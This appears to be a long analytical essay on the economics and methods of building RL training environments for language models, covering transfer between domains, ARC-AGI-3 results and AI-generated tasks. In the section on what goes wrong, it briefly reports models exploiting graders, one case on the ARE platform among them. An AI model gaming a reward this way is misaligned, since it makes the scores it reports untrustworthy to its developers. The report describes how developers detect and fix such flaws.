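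Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining $5.3 billion is an upper limit on its spending on purchased data, because it also covered salaries, marketing and everything else.

Compute budgets also include some of the cost of making environments. Testing a new task's difficulty with 128 rollouts at $7.50 each costs $960, as much as many vendors charge for the task. Vendors also use a lot of compute. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

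A low share of spending on environments has two possible explanations. Environments may be cheap, so that labs already have about as many as they can use and another $100 million would add little. Or more money may not expand the supply quickly, so that another $100 million would mostly buy buggy software and graders that are easy to cheat. Environments would be holding progress back only in the second case.

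To tell whether supply is tight, we would need to know how many more usable tasks labs get when they spend more. Mercor's rapid growth shows that spending can double within months, but revenue depends on both price and quantity, so it doesn't show how many more tasks labs bought. If labs spent twice as much and received twice as many tasks that were equally hard and passed the same checks, the extra money would be expanding supply. If they received only a few more, or had to reject a growing share, supply would be tight.

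A lab short of environments might also keep training on tasks after the pass rate is well above 70%, or run far more rollouts on each task than it would like. In a shortage, vendors would have long waiting lists. The founder's account of being unable to make good tasks fast enough is evidence of this, though sellers have an interest in describing good tasks as scarce.

The most direct way to test whether tasks or compute is the tighter constraint would be to train three copies of the same model. The first would get the usual tasks and compute, the second twice as many tasks of the same quality, and the third the usual tasks and twice the compute. If the second copy improved on the first much more than the third did, tasks would be the tighter constraint. Leading labs could run this experiment, but they have good commercial reasons not to publish the result.

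The commenter on Greenblatt's post favoured the second explanation and expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. Companies can buy more compute through an established industrial process, but they have no equivalent way to produce more environments quickly.

Compute doesn't arrive immediately either. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. A lab that orders chips now has the same period to hire supervisors, train them and build copies of the software it needs. It can have the people and software ready when the new model arrives, but it can't finish the tasks before then because it has to calibrate them on that model. For work that an expert can do and check within hours or days, the evidence fits shortages of months better than a delay of years.

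## How far does training on some tasks carry over to others?

Labs may be able to get enough training tasks for any one kind of work within months, but the total they need depends on how many kinds of work need their own. If a model trained on mathematics and programming also became good at accounting, tasks from a few fields would be enough. If it improved only at the kinds of work it had practised, developers would have to build tasks for nearly every job.

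A made-up calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations with 20 skills each, and a model needs 500 tasks to learn a skill. At $1,000 a task, which is within the range labs were paying in early 2026, the total is

1,000 × 20 × 500 × $1,000 = $10 billion

| How far training carries over | Tasks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks teach ten related skills | 1 million | $1 billion |
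| 500 tasks teach one skill | 10 million | $10 billion |
| 500 tasks teach a tenth of a skill | 100 million | $100 billion |

The middle figure is about what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading lab could afford it. The highest would strain any lab's budget, and labs might run out of experts before they ran out of money. If each task took an expert ten hours, 100 million tasks would take 500,000 experts a year of full-time work.

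All four inputs are guesses. The calculation also leaves out the need to replace tasks as they become too easy for models, and it assumes that someone can write and grade a task for every skill at this price.

### What exactly carries over?

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that had mastered Go couldn't play chess.

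The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is another method that transferred widely. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that more data and compute alone kept raising scores for years after the design was published in 2017. A method like this saves researchers from inventing a new one for each field, but they still need data from each field. AlphaZero generated its own data by playing against itself, but few occupations allow data to be generated this way.

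A trained model can also learn without changing its parameters, by using what it has read or tried earlier in the same conversation. This is called in-context learning. A model that was good enough at it could learn an insurance office's procedures from the manual and a few corrections, without anyone having to build 500 tasks beforehand.

There is some evidence that in-context learning itself transfers. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems while a teacher that knew the solution gave it feedback over several turns. They then tested it on programming, with feedback from software tests. Its first attempts were about as good as the original model's, but it made better use of corrections and improved more over the conversation.

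### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Most experiments on transfer train a model with RL in one field and test it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test, from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions, and from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test called ACPBench.

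The planning result is probably much less impressive than it looks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on mathematics problems from the same project, and its ACPBench score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%. The trained models in the two studies did about equally well, so most of the earlier study's 55-point gain seems to come from how its researchers tested the untrained model. That model may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give its answers in the expected form.

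Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same training to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows scores in per cent before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
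| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Outside mathematics, training on the same problems often helped one model and hurt the other. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model, so RL may have had less ability left to bring out in Gemma. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen's AIME 2025 score further, from 25.2% to 31.4%, and its planning score from 66.1% to 72.1%, but made its tool use and instruction following slightly worse.

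Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain such mixed results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Suppose a model sometimes solves problems by algebra and sometimes by checking every case. If algebra earns more rewards during training, the model will also use it more often on new problems that resemble the old ones. That helps when algebra works but hurts when the problem requires checking every case, so on this account training can transfer badly even between fields that look alike.

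Training models to imitate worked solutions did more damage than RL did. When the same researchers had both models imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions to mathematics problems, Gemma's programming score fell from 30.5% to 8.9% and Qwen's fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, though Qwen's science score rose more than it had under RL. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that RL on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitation does, but improves them little. Developers who record experts at work usually train models to imitate the recordings, so they may have to mix in other material to preserve the model's other skills.

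### Which fields need their own tasks?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 tasks from one of six fields, then tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training tasks came from another field. They made large gains on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output without running it only when they had trained on the same kind of task.

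The researchers suggest that RL in almost any field could bring out what Qwen had already learned about mathematics, code and science, because its pretraining had covered those fields thoroughly. Even there, training on other subjects raised scores much less on the harder tests than on the easier ones.

A model trained on all six sets of tasks together did at least about as well in each field as a model trained on that field alone. Developers can therefore cover several fields in one run without losing much, although six is few compared with the number of occupations. Labs have good reasons to train on difficult tasks, but these may transfer less well than easy ones. Keeping mainly the harder mathematics problems in the training data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on a fairly easy programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

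These tests mostly require a single answer, while office work usually takes many steps. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions. Its score on that task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in other areas: from 52.0 to 63.5 for software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to other software tools. The researchers conclude that the model learned how environments respond in general. But the gains in other areas appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may come from learning what kind of answer the grader scored highly. The scores also measure how well the model predicts an environment's response, which is different from acting well in it.

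*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) tests agents that take actions. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, prepared them better for simulated science experiments than training on more realistic household tasks. The researchers recommend environments that contain a lot of information and require complex planning, even if they don't resemble the intended job. If this holds more widely, developers could replace some expensive copies of workplace software with cheap puzzles.

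### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

If RL mainly brings out what pretraining has already taught, it will transfer easily to well-documented fields and poorly to the rest. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the premise by running a small Qwen model alongside its RL-trained version. The original model generated the text, except that they used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed.

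A combination of the two models that used the trained model's choice of token at only about 4% of positions solved 18.4% of 120 competition problems, compared with 10.0% for the original model and 19.3% for the trained one. Making the original model begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%. So the original model could already produce most of a solution once something steered it. But a single token can redirect a whole solution, and the experiment doesn't show that the original model would have chosen those tokens by itself.

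Another test gives both models many attempts at each problem and counts the problems that each model solves at least once. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B with 1,024 attempts solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before RL on mathematics and 25 afterwards. On the 2025 problems, it solved 23 before and 25 afterwards. These differences are small, and some of the successes could be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, the share solved rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when training included code, so RL clearly widened what the model could do on that task within a fixed number of attempts.

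*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by making a model more reliable at small steps it can already do. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a problem with ten independent steps about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. If the model can't already do some of the steps, developers have to supply examples first.

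### What does ARC-AGI-3 show?

A better test of transfer would use tasks that no developer could have prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be such a test. It consists of turn-based games on a small coloured grid, and the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers kept most of the games private, avoided language and cultural symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. People could solve all of the games, but in March 2026 every leading AI system scored below 1%.

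In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave an explanation that fits narrow transfer. He said that developers had trained their models heavily for coding, and that the models would often mistake an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two set-ups.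 In the Standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in a few months.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But the adapter features that ARC Prize describes help the model remember and don't explain the games to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the first score had badly understated how well it could learn within a game.

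It is less clear that Astra's skill came from training on very different tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' models had already been trained on a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used those tests' number codes for colours without being told them. Even if the real games are kept secret, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results.

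Astra's result could therefore mean that skills transfer widely, or that developers can cover a whole family of puzzles with cheap generated tasks. Either would reduce the need for human-made data on such problems. In both cases, we learn little about jobs where people dispute the goals or wait a long time for results, and ARC Prize itself stresses that its games have fixed rules and clear endings.

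### How uneven are models at real work?

GPT-5.6 Sol's results were very uneven. According to OpenAI, it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can finish in minutes. Memory settings explain part of that contrast. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of everyday computer programs, OpenAI reports scores of 65.7% for Sol and 72.6% for Astra.

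Percentage scores on different tests depend on how hard each test is, so they can't show exactly how uneven a model's abilities are. Changes over time on a private test are more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks with thousands of input files. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 727 Elo points higher than its predecessor, K2.6. On the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 98% of comparisons between the two. Moonshot couldn't train on the private tasks, but it could have trained on similar office work, so the gain could come from either broad transfer between tasks or training that covered more of this kind of work.

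### How much practice do people need?

People are the standard example of a learner that needs little data. Someone who took in three or four words a second, the rate in Bio Anchors, for 16 hours a day would meet about 1.5 billion words by age 20, far more than any real person does. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly 18 trillion words, or about 12,000 times as many.

This comparison is unfair in some ways. Beam learned about far more subjects than any one person knows. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and evolution gave them the head start that greghb pointed out.

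If evolution and upbringing count as a person's earlier training, it is fairer to ask how much experience an already trained model needs to learn something new. The best direct comparison with people comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In these games, it needed less experience than people did. The benchmark's designers had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

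Evolution probably didn't supply knowledge the way pretraining does. The human genome's roughly three billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The genome has room for instincts and a good way of learning, but very few facts. This supports Kokotajlo's point that a much more efficient learning method is possible, though evolution took an enormous amount of experience to produce one.

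In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that such a method wouldn't be enough. Evolution tested its learners on a great variety of problems, and he doubts that AI researchers could judge a new method without a similarly varied set. If he is right, automated AI research might also need such a set to find one. He also points out that even a very efficient learner needs something to learn from. The internet holds plenty of advice on negotiating or raising money, but hardly any complete records of people doing either. The lack of records would matter less for a model that can learn on the job, since it could collect its own experience once deployed, but it would first have to be useful enough for a customer to deploy it.

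### What would each view predict?

Reed thinks AI systems have uneven abilities because their training data are uneven. In his view, models are good at programming because public code records the work itself, and developers fix other weaknesses one at a time. He cites Mechanize's description of an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. The ARC Prize Foundation argued similarly before Astra that models can automate a field only if pretraining covered it well and its answers can be checked exactly.

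Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about training on a wide range of tasks. By Reed's account, he compares RL with pretraining at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 learned to predict text from a wide range of web pages and could then attempt tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, such as summarising. RL on enough different tasks might produce general skill in the same way. Reed finds the analogy weak and says he would have expected AI companies to have demonstrated such generalisation by now.

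If Reed is right, a model will stay weak in fields without their own training data even as it improves elsewhere, and the 900th occupation will cost about as much to cover as the first. If training on many fields produces general skill, models should get better at fields left out of training as more fields are added, and each new occupation should need fewer tasks than the last. The illustration's total could then fall well below $10 billion, even if the first hundred occupations were expensive.

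To test whether training on more fields improves performance on new ones, researchers could train copies of a model on 10, 50 and 250 fields, with the same total number of tasks, and compare them on fields that none had practised. Cheng, Hao and colleagues provide only limited evidence. On two tests outside their six fields, their 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the best comparison model, which had trained on a narrower range of tasks. Their 32-billion-parameter model matched the best comparison model on one test and beat it by 5.5 points on the other.

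## Can AI systems produce their own training data and environments?

If models could build the environments, write the tasks and grade the attempts, labs could cover every occupation cheaply, even if each needed its own tasks. Labs could then make up for a shortage of data by using more compute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a shortage of what people supply, such as expert answers, from a shortage of the model's own attempts. A lab can fix the second kind by running the model more. Researchers have tried several ways of replacing human material with more attempts, and these differ mainly in how much human work they start from.

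### Breaking code that works

The easiest way to make a problem with a known answer is to start from the answer. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) introduced bugs into 128 popular Python projects that came with tests. For some bugs, they asked a language model to put a mistake into a function or to rewrite the function from its description alone. For others, they used a simple program to delete a loop or swap an operator. They also had a model undo the developers' past improvements, and they combined small bugs into larger ones.

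They then ran each project's tests and kept a bug only if it made a previously passing test fail. About half of the candidate bugs met this condition. The failing test is used to grade attempted fixes, and a language model writes the bug report.

This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than three cents each, plus about 20 hours of one researcher's work. The researcher spent most of those hours checking how to install each project and run its tests, which took about eight minutes per project.

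To test the tasks, Yang's team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of them, and trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to imitate 5,016 of the successful attempts. Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same tools. Training on manufactured bugs can therefore improve a model, but Qwen learned by copying a stronger model, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model could improve this way by itself.

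Bugs from the simple program were surprisingly useful for training. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of solved tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% after training on reversed improvements and 8.6% after training on the simple program's bugs. It got the lowest score, 5.7%, after training on bugs that a language model had inserted on request.

The same approach works for other software. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which agents break a working command-line environment so that other agents can practise repairing it.

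### One model that sets and solves the bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a single model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, in two roles, without using a stronger model. This is a form of self-play, like AlphaZero's training.

In the first role, the model explores a software project, works out how to run its tests and adds a bug to the code. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. A program checks that the bug is real and that every changed file contributes to it. In the second role, the same model has to repair the code, with the removed tests as its only description of the bug. A failed repair can become the starting point for another task.

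Setting a bug earns a reward that depends on s, the share of attempts that fix it:

reward = 1 − 1.8s

The model gets the most reward by creating bugs that it can only just fix. A bug that it fixes in one of ten attempts brings a reward of 0.82, while one that it fixes in half its attempts brings only 0.1. The reward is −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

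The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a copy that trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. It also did better than a copy that trained only on repairing bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests a steady supply of new bugs matters.

Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as the carefully designed reward, perhaps because a few attempts give only a rough estimate of how hard a bug is. The instructions mattered more. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model settled into trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It learned more when they told it to remove large pieces of code or reverse past changes.

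People still wrote the software that the model broke, and Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play can go far without human-written code. They point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but not the knowledge that real programs contain. *SWE-growth* (2026) relies more heavily on human records. It trains its bug-setting model on examples built from problems that developers have already resolved. A separate teacher model, which stays fixed during training, attempts the same bugs as the learner.

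### Writing an environment from scratch

Most office work has no large public stock of tested code to break. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, had language models write the software as well as the tasks. Suppose the environment is an online shop's order system:

1. A model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what kind of system each task would need. A request to change a delivery address implies an order system.
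2. The model plans what the system stores, which rules it follows and which operations it offers, then writes the program.
3. One agent tries out the operations, including some that ought to fail, such as cancelling an order that doesn't exist. Another agent reads the code and the results and judges whether the program behaved correctly. After 100 such calls, the researchers discard the environment if it scores below 85%.
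4. A model fills the database with customers and orders, writes a difficult task that fits them, and breaks the task into a checklist. For each item, it writes a short function that inspects the final database. The score is the share of these checks that pass.

Because the checks look only at the final state, they accept any route that leads there.

The result was 191 environments, averaging 19 operations each, and about 7,000 tasks. Each environment cost about $1.02 to make and each task about 6 cents, for a total of roughly $640. Testing accounted for three quarters of the cost of an environment. In early 2026, labs were paying vendors $200 to $2,000 for a single task, though those tasks were usually much harder to write.

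The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a larger Qwen model's attempts in 140 of the environments, then trained it with RL in the other 51. The table shows the percentage scores of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1, which helped write the environments, on three existing tests of tool use.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After imitation | After imitation and RL | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Multi-Turn | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 40.0 |
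| Tau-Bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 57.5 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

On two of the tests, most of the gain came from imitating the larger model. But RL without imitation still raised the BFCL score to 37.6%, so the environments were useful on their own. The trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on one test and well below it on the others.

A smaller Qwen model gained about as much from training on the half of the environments least similar to those in the BFCL benchmark as from training on the most similar half. This suggests that the model learned general habits of using software.

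### Fitting an environment to its learner

A fixed environment stops being useful once the model has mastered it. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the environment behaves rather than replacing it, and keeps the original task and grader.

One example comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, where the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. A program can make this harder by hiding the mug in a closed drawer before the agent starts, cutting the description of the room to two sentences, or adding a second task, such as heating a potato, so that the agent has to follow a longer plan. It can make the task easier by washing the mug in advance.

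A language model chooses most of these changes. It reads the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness, writes a change that targets it, and has the agent try again to see whether the difficulty is right. For example, if a coding agent keeps submitting fixes without testing them, the modified environment can reject every submission until the agent has run the tests.

In most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues turned the agent's attempts into written advice it could consult on new tasks, instead of retraining it. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 47.7% of the SWE-bench Verified problems without advice. Advice from 300 modified environments raised this to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for the same number of original environments and 50.4% for environments made with SWE-smith. The same Gemini model designed the changes to the environments, so it wasn't learning from a stronger one. These differences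 are fairly small. In the main comparison, modified environments beat the originals by 2.7 points, about the standard deviation between repeated runs.

They also used RL to train Qwen3-8B-Base. On ALFWorld, the model succeeded 88.4% of the time after training in modified environments and 85.5% after training in the originals. On unfamiliar kinds of household tasks, it did slightly worse after training in the modified environments (88.8%) than in the originals (89.6%).

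Modifying environments in this way gives developers more training material, and perhaps better material, with graders they already trust. It doesn't help with occupations for which nobody has built an environment, so it does little to widen the range of work covered.

### How much do developers generate?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an agent that built 1,827 environments for general work, containing 4,417 tasks. DeepSeek also trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from real software projects and 50,275 search tasks. AI wrote the questions for the search tasks, but the search environment was real. Wholly generated environments therefore supplied only a small part of the training tasks.

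Research groups have generated their own collections of environments, some of them much larger. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments with their own databases, covering areas such as shopping, finance and travel. *SynthTools* (2025) reports 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks. Its language models imitate the tools' responses, which avoids writing the software but risks inconsistent behaviour. In *Agent-World* (2026), agents fill the databases with real data from the web, and the environments fall into more than 2,000 categories.

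Real code remains a rich source of training tasks, but much of it is unusable. *SWE-Next* (2026) ran 102,582 pairs of program versions, from before and after a change, and kept only changes that made more tests pass without breaking others. That left 2,308 tasks, or about one in 44, after 30 hours of processing. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) selects one million of six million proposed changes to convert into tasks. Where developers wrote no suitable test, an agent writes one. This yields many more tasks, but the grading of those tasks depends on how well the agent writes tests.

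### Why setting a problem can be easier than solving it

A model can give itself useful practice by setting tasks that take longer to solve than to create and check. For example, it can delete a 200-line function in seconds, and a computer can run the tests in minutes, but rewriting the function may take hours. The model doesn't need to be able to solve the task it sets, because the original code proves that a solution exists.

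A grader can also improve a model that only sometimes succeeds. On a sample of 50 EnvScaler tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.8 out of 100 on a single attempt and 69.4 on the best of eight. RL can make those better attempts more common.

The advantage is smaller when no working solution exists beforehand. When DeepSeek's agent makes a generated task harder, it also has to update the solution and the grading program. It can't safely set a task if it can neither write a correct solution nor check someone else's. Tasks made by breaking existing software avoid this limit, but they only require a model to rebuild what people have already made.

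*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar trade-off between how easy a task is to set and how easy it is to check. It is easy to check whether a database ended up in the right state, but someone has to construct a task that has one right state. A task that asks why a computer system failed is easy to set but hard to grade.

*QUEST* (2026) trained agents on the more open-ended work of researching a question and writing a report with citations. It used only generated tasks, scored with branching rubrics. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, came close to or beat closed commercial agents on eight tests. So generated tasks can work even when they have no exact answers. But it is easier to use a rubric to check whether a report covers the required facts than whether its conclusion is wise.

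### What goes wrong

A language model that misunderstands its own task may write a grader with the same misunderstanding, and training will then reward the wrong behaviour. Errors also compound over a long attempt. Suppose an EnvScaler environment only just passes the threshold of handling 85% of test calls correctly, and its faults occur at random. An attempt with 15 calls, about the average, would avoid every fault only 9% of the time (0.85¹⁵). Most environments probably do better, since the testing agent deliberately makes awkward calls. Even so, adding RL slightly lowered the Tau-Bench score of the smallest Qwen model. Song and colleagues attribute this to noisy rewards, to which weak models are more vulnerable.

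Models also learn to exploit graders. Jiaxin Zhang reports that during RL on ARE, a platform for simulated agent tasks, a model found a way to cheat the grader, which the developers then had to fix. In another project, a grader judged code without running it, and its scores depended more on the agent's explanations than on whether the repair worked.

Developers now use agents to find flaws in training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which several agents attempt each new task and a separate one inspects the results for factual errors, mismatched instructions and ways to cheat. A repair agent then fixes what it can, and the task is inspected again. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar loop that also checks for leaked answers and rejects weak tests. More compute can therefore improve graders, but running more inspecting agents won't help if they miss the same problems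 as the agents that wrote the task.

Some researchers have tried to train models without a grader. Yu and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for giving the answer most of its other attempts gave, or for being confident. But they report that RL improved some models' mathematics even when the rewards were spurious, apparently by bringing out reasoning the models had learned in pretraining. A rising score therefore does not prove that a model has taught itself anything new.

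Lack of variety is a further problem. In the EnvScaler experiments, the steepest gains came from the first 20 environments. Agent-World's average score roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments, then levelled off. Generated tasks can also be simpler than real ones. In Endless Terminals, models improved a great deal on generated command-line tasks but much less on tasks that people had written, unless they had first trained on worked examples.

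### Will AI take over environment building suddenly?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that the benefits of using AI to build environments should arrive gradually, because models will be able to help people build mediocre environments before they can build excellent ones alone. He thought that some of these benefits had already arrived, and he saw no reason to expect a threshold beyond which the supply of environments would suddenly grow and AI progress would jump.

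He guessed that engineers need a few days to create a high-quality environment of a new kind. To do most of this work alone, a model would therefore have to complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, and do so with 80% reliability. He expected models to reach that level in about three years, around 2028. Models that make their own environments could eventually speed up AI progress, much as automated AI research could, but he expected that effect to build slowly too.

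One reader saw a tension between expecting large gains from automated environment building and expecting progress to stay on trend. Greenblatt replied that the trend already depends on a steady series of such gains and would slow without them.

The published methods broadly support his view. In April 2025, Yang's team checked every project's installation by hand. By December, the model in the self-play experiment could work out on its own how to run a project's tests, and DeepSeek was using an agent to set up software projects. In September 2026, the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash report described agents that build, attempt, inspect and repair environments, while employees contribute examples of tasks the model failed. People's work has shifted from building environments towards deciding what they should contain. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which covers engineering work in the semiconductor industry, still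 starts from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed.

Steady gains in what models can do may still cause a sudden increase in the supply of environments, because the last few percentage points of automation raise output far more than the first. If AI does 90% of the work on an environment, each hour of human labour produces ten times as many environments as it would without AI. At 99% it produces a hundred times as many, and once no human labour is needed, only compute limits the supply.

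AI systems may already be able to create training tasks for repairing bugs in existing software without human help, since the self-play method needs nobody once the projects are installed. They apparently can't yet do this for other kinds of work, because labs were still paying experts hundreds of dollars per task in 2026. That would make little sense if a model could write equally good tasks for a few cents. The leading American labs publish little about their methods, so they may be further ahead than the public evidence suggests.

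### What would a shared world cost to simulate?

If AIs competed for survival in a shared world, as Karnofsky suggested, developers wouldn't need a grader, but they would have to simulate the world.

Bio Anchors' evolutionary estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP counts only nervous systems, at 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, and leaves out the compute needed to simulate their environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation of evolution would have to compute those too, though he didn't know in how much detail. The computer game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while a British supercomputer for weather and climate, which models little besides the atmosphere, performs 6 × 10¹⁶.

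Kokotajlo replied with a rough calculation. If the nervous systems take 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, a developer could spend another 4 × 10²⁴ on the world and raise the total by only 40%, which is trivial for an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per square metre

Each ten-metre square of land or sea would get about 10¹² FLOP per second, roughly what Kokotajlo assumed a high-end graphics card provides. He thought this was probably enough for a detailed physical simulation, especially if the developer simulated a smaller planet or used less compute on empty areas.

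That would be far too little compute to give every animal such detailed surroundings. Bio Anchors assumes about 10²¹ tiny worms and similar creatures are alive at any time, which leaves about 4,000 FLOP per second for each. Giving each one 10¹¹ FLOP per second would make the whole simulation take about ten million times as much compute. Kokotajlo doubted that the worms mattered much. If the simulation included only 10 billion human-sized creatures, each would get about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which he thought would allow nearly photorealistic graphics.

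Sempere doubted that the world could be divided so neatly, because animals and objects move between squares and the computers would have to keep the boundaries consistent. Simulating empty areas in less detail raises the same problem and also uses more memory. Kokotajlo accepted that such a simulation would take extremely long to run, but said he was only asking whether the computation would work. Sempere answered that the amount of compute would then no longer predict when anyone could run the simulation.

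None of this affects forecasts for the next few years. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 500 billion times as large as the one Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Sempere thought his objection should change people's views by between 0.1% and 10%, depending on how much they relied on the evolutionary estimate.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that also applies to much smaller worlds. The software that simulates an environment may not become more efficient as fast as the models that learn in it. Suppose the environment uses 1% of the compute in a training run, and better algorithms divide the model's compute by three each year while the environment's compute stays the same. After four years, the environment would use about 45% of the total. The rise would be smaller if the better algorithms also needed fewer attempts, because the environment would then run less often.

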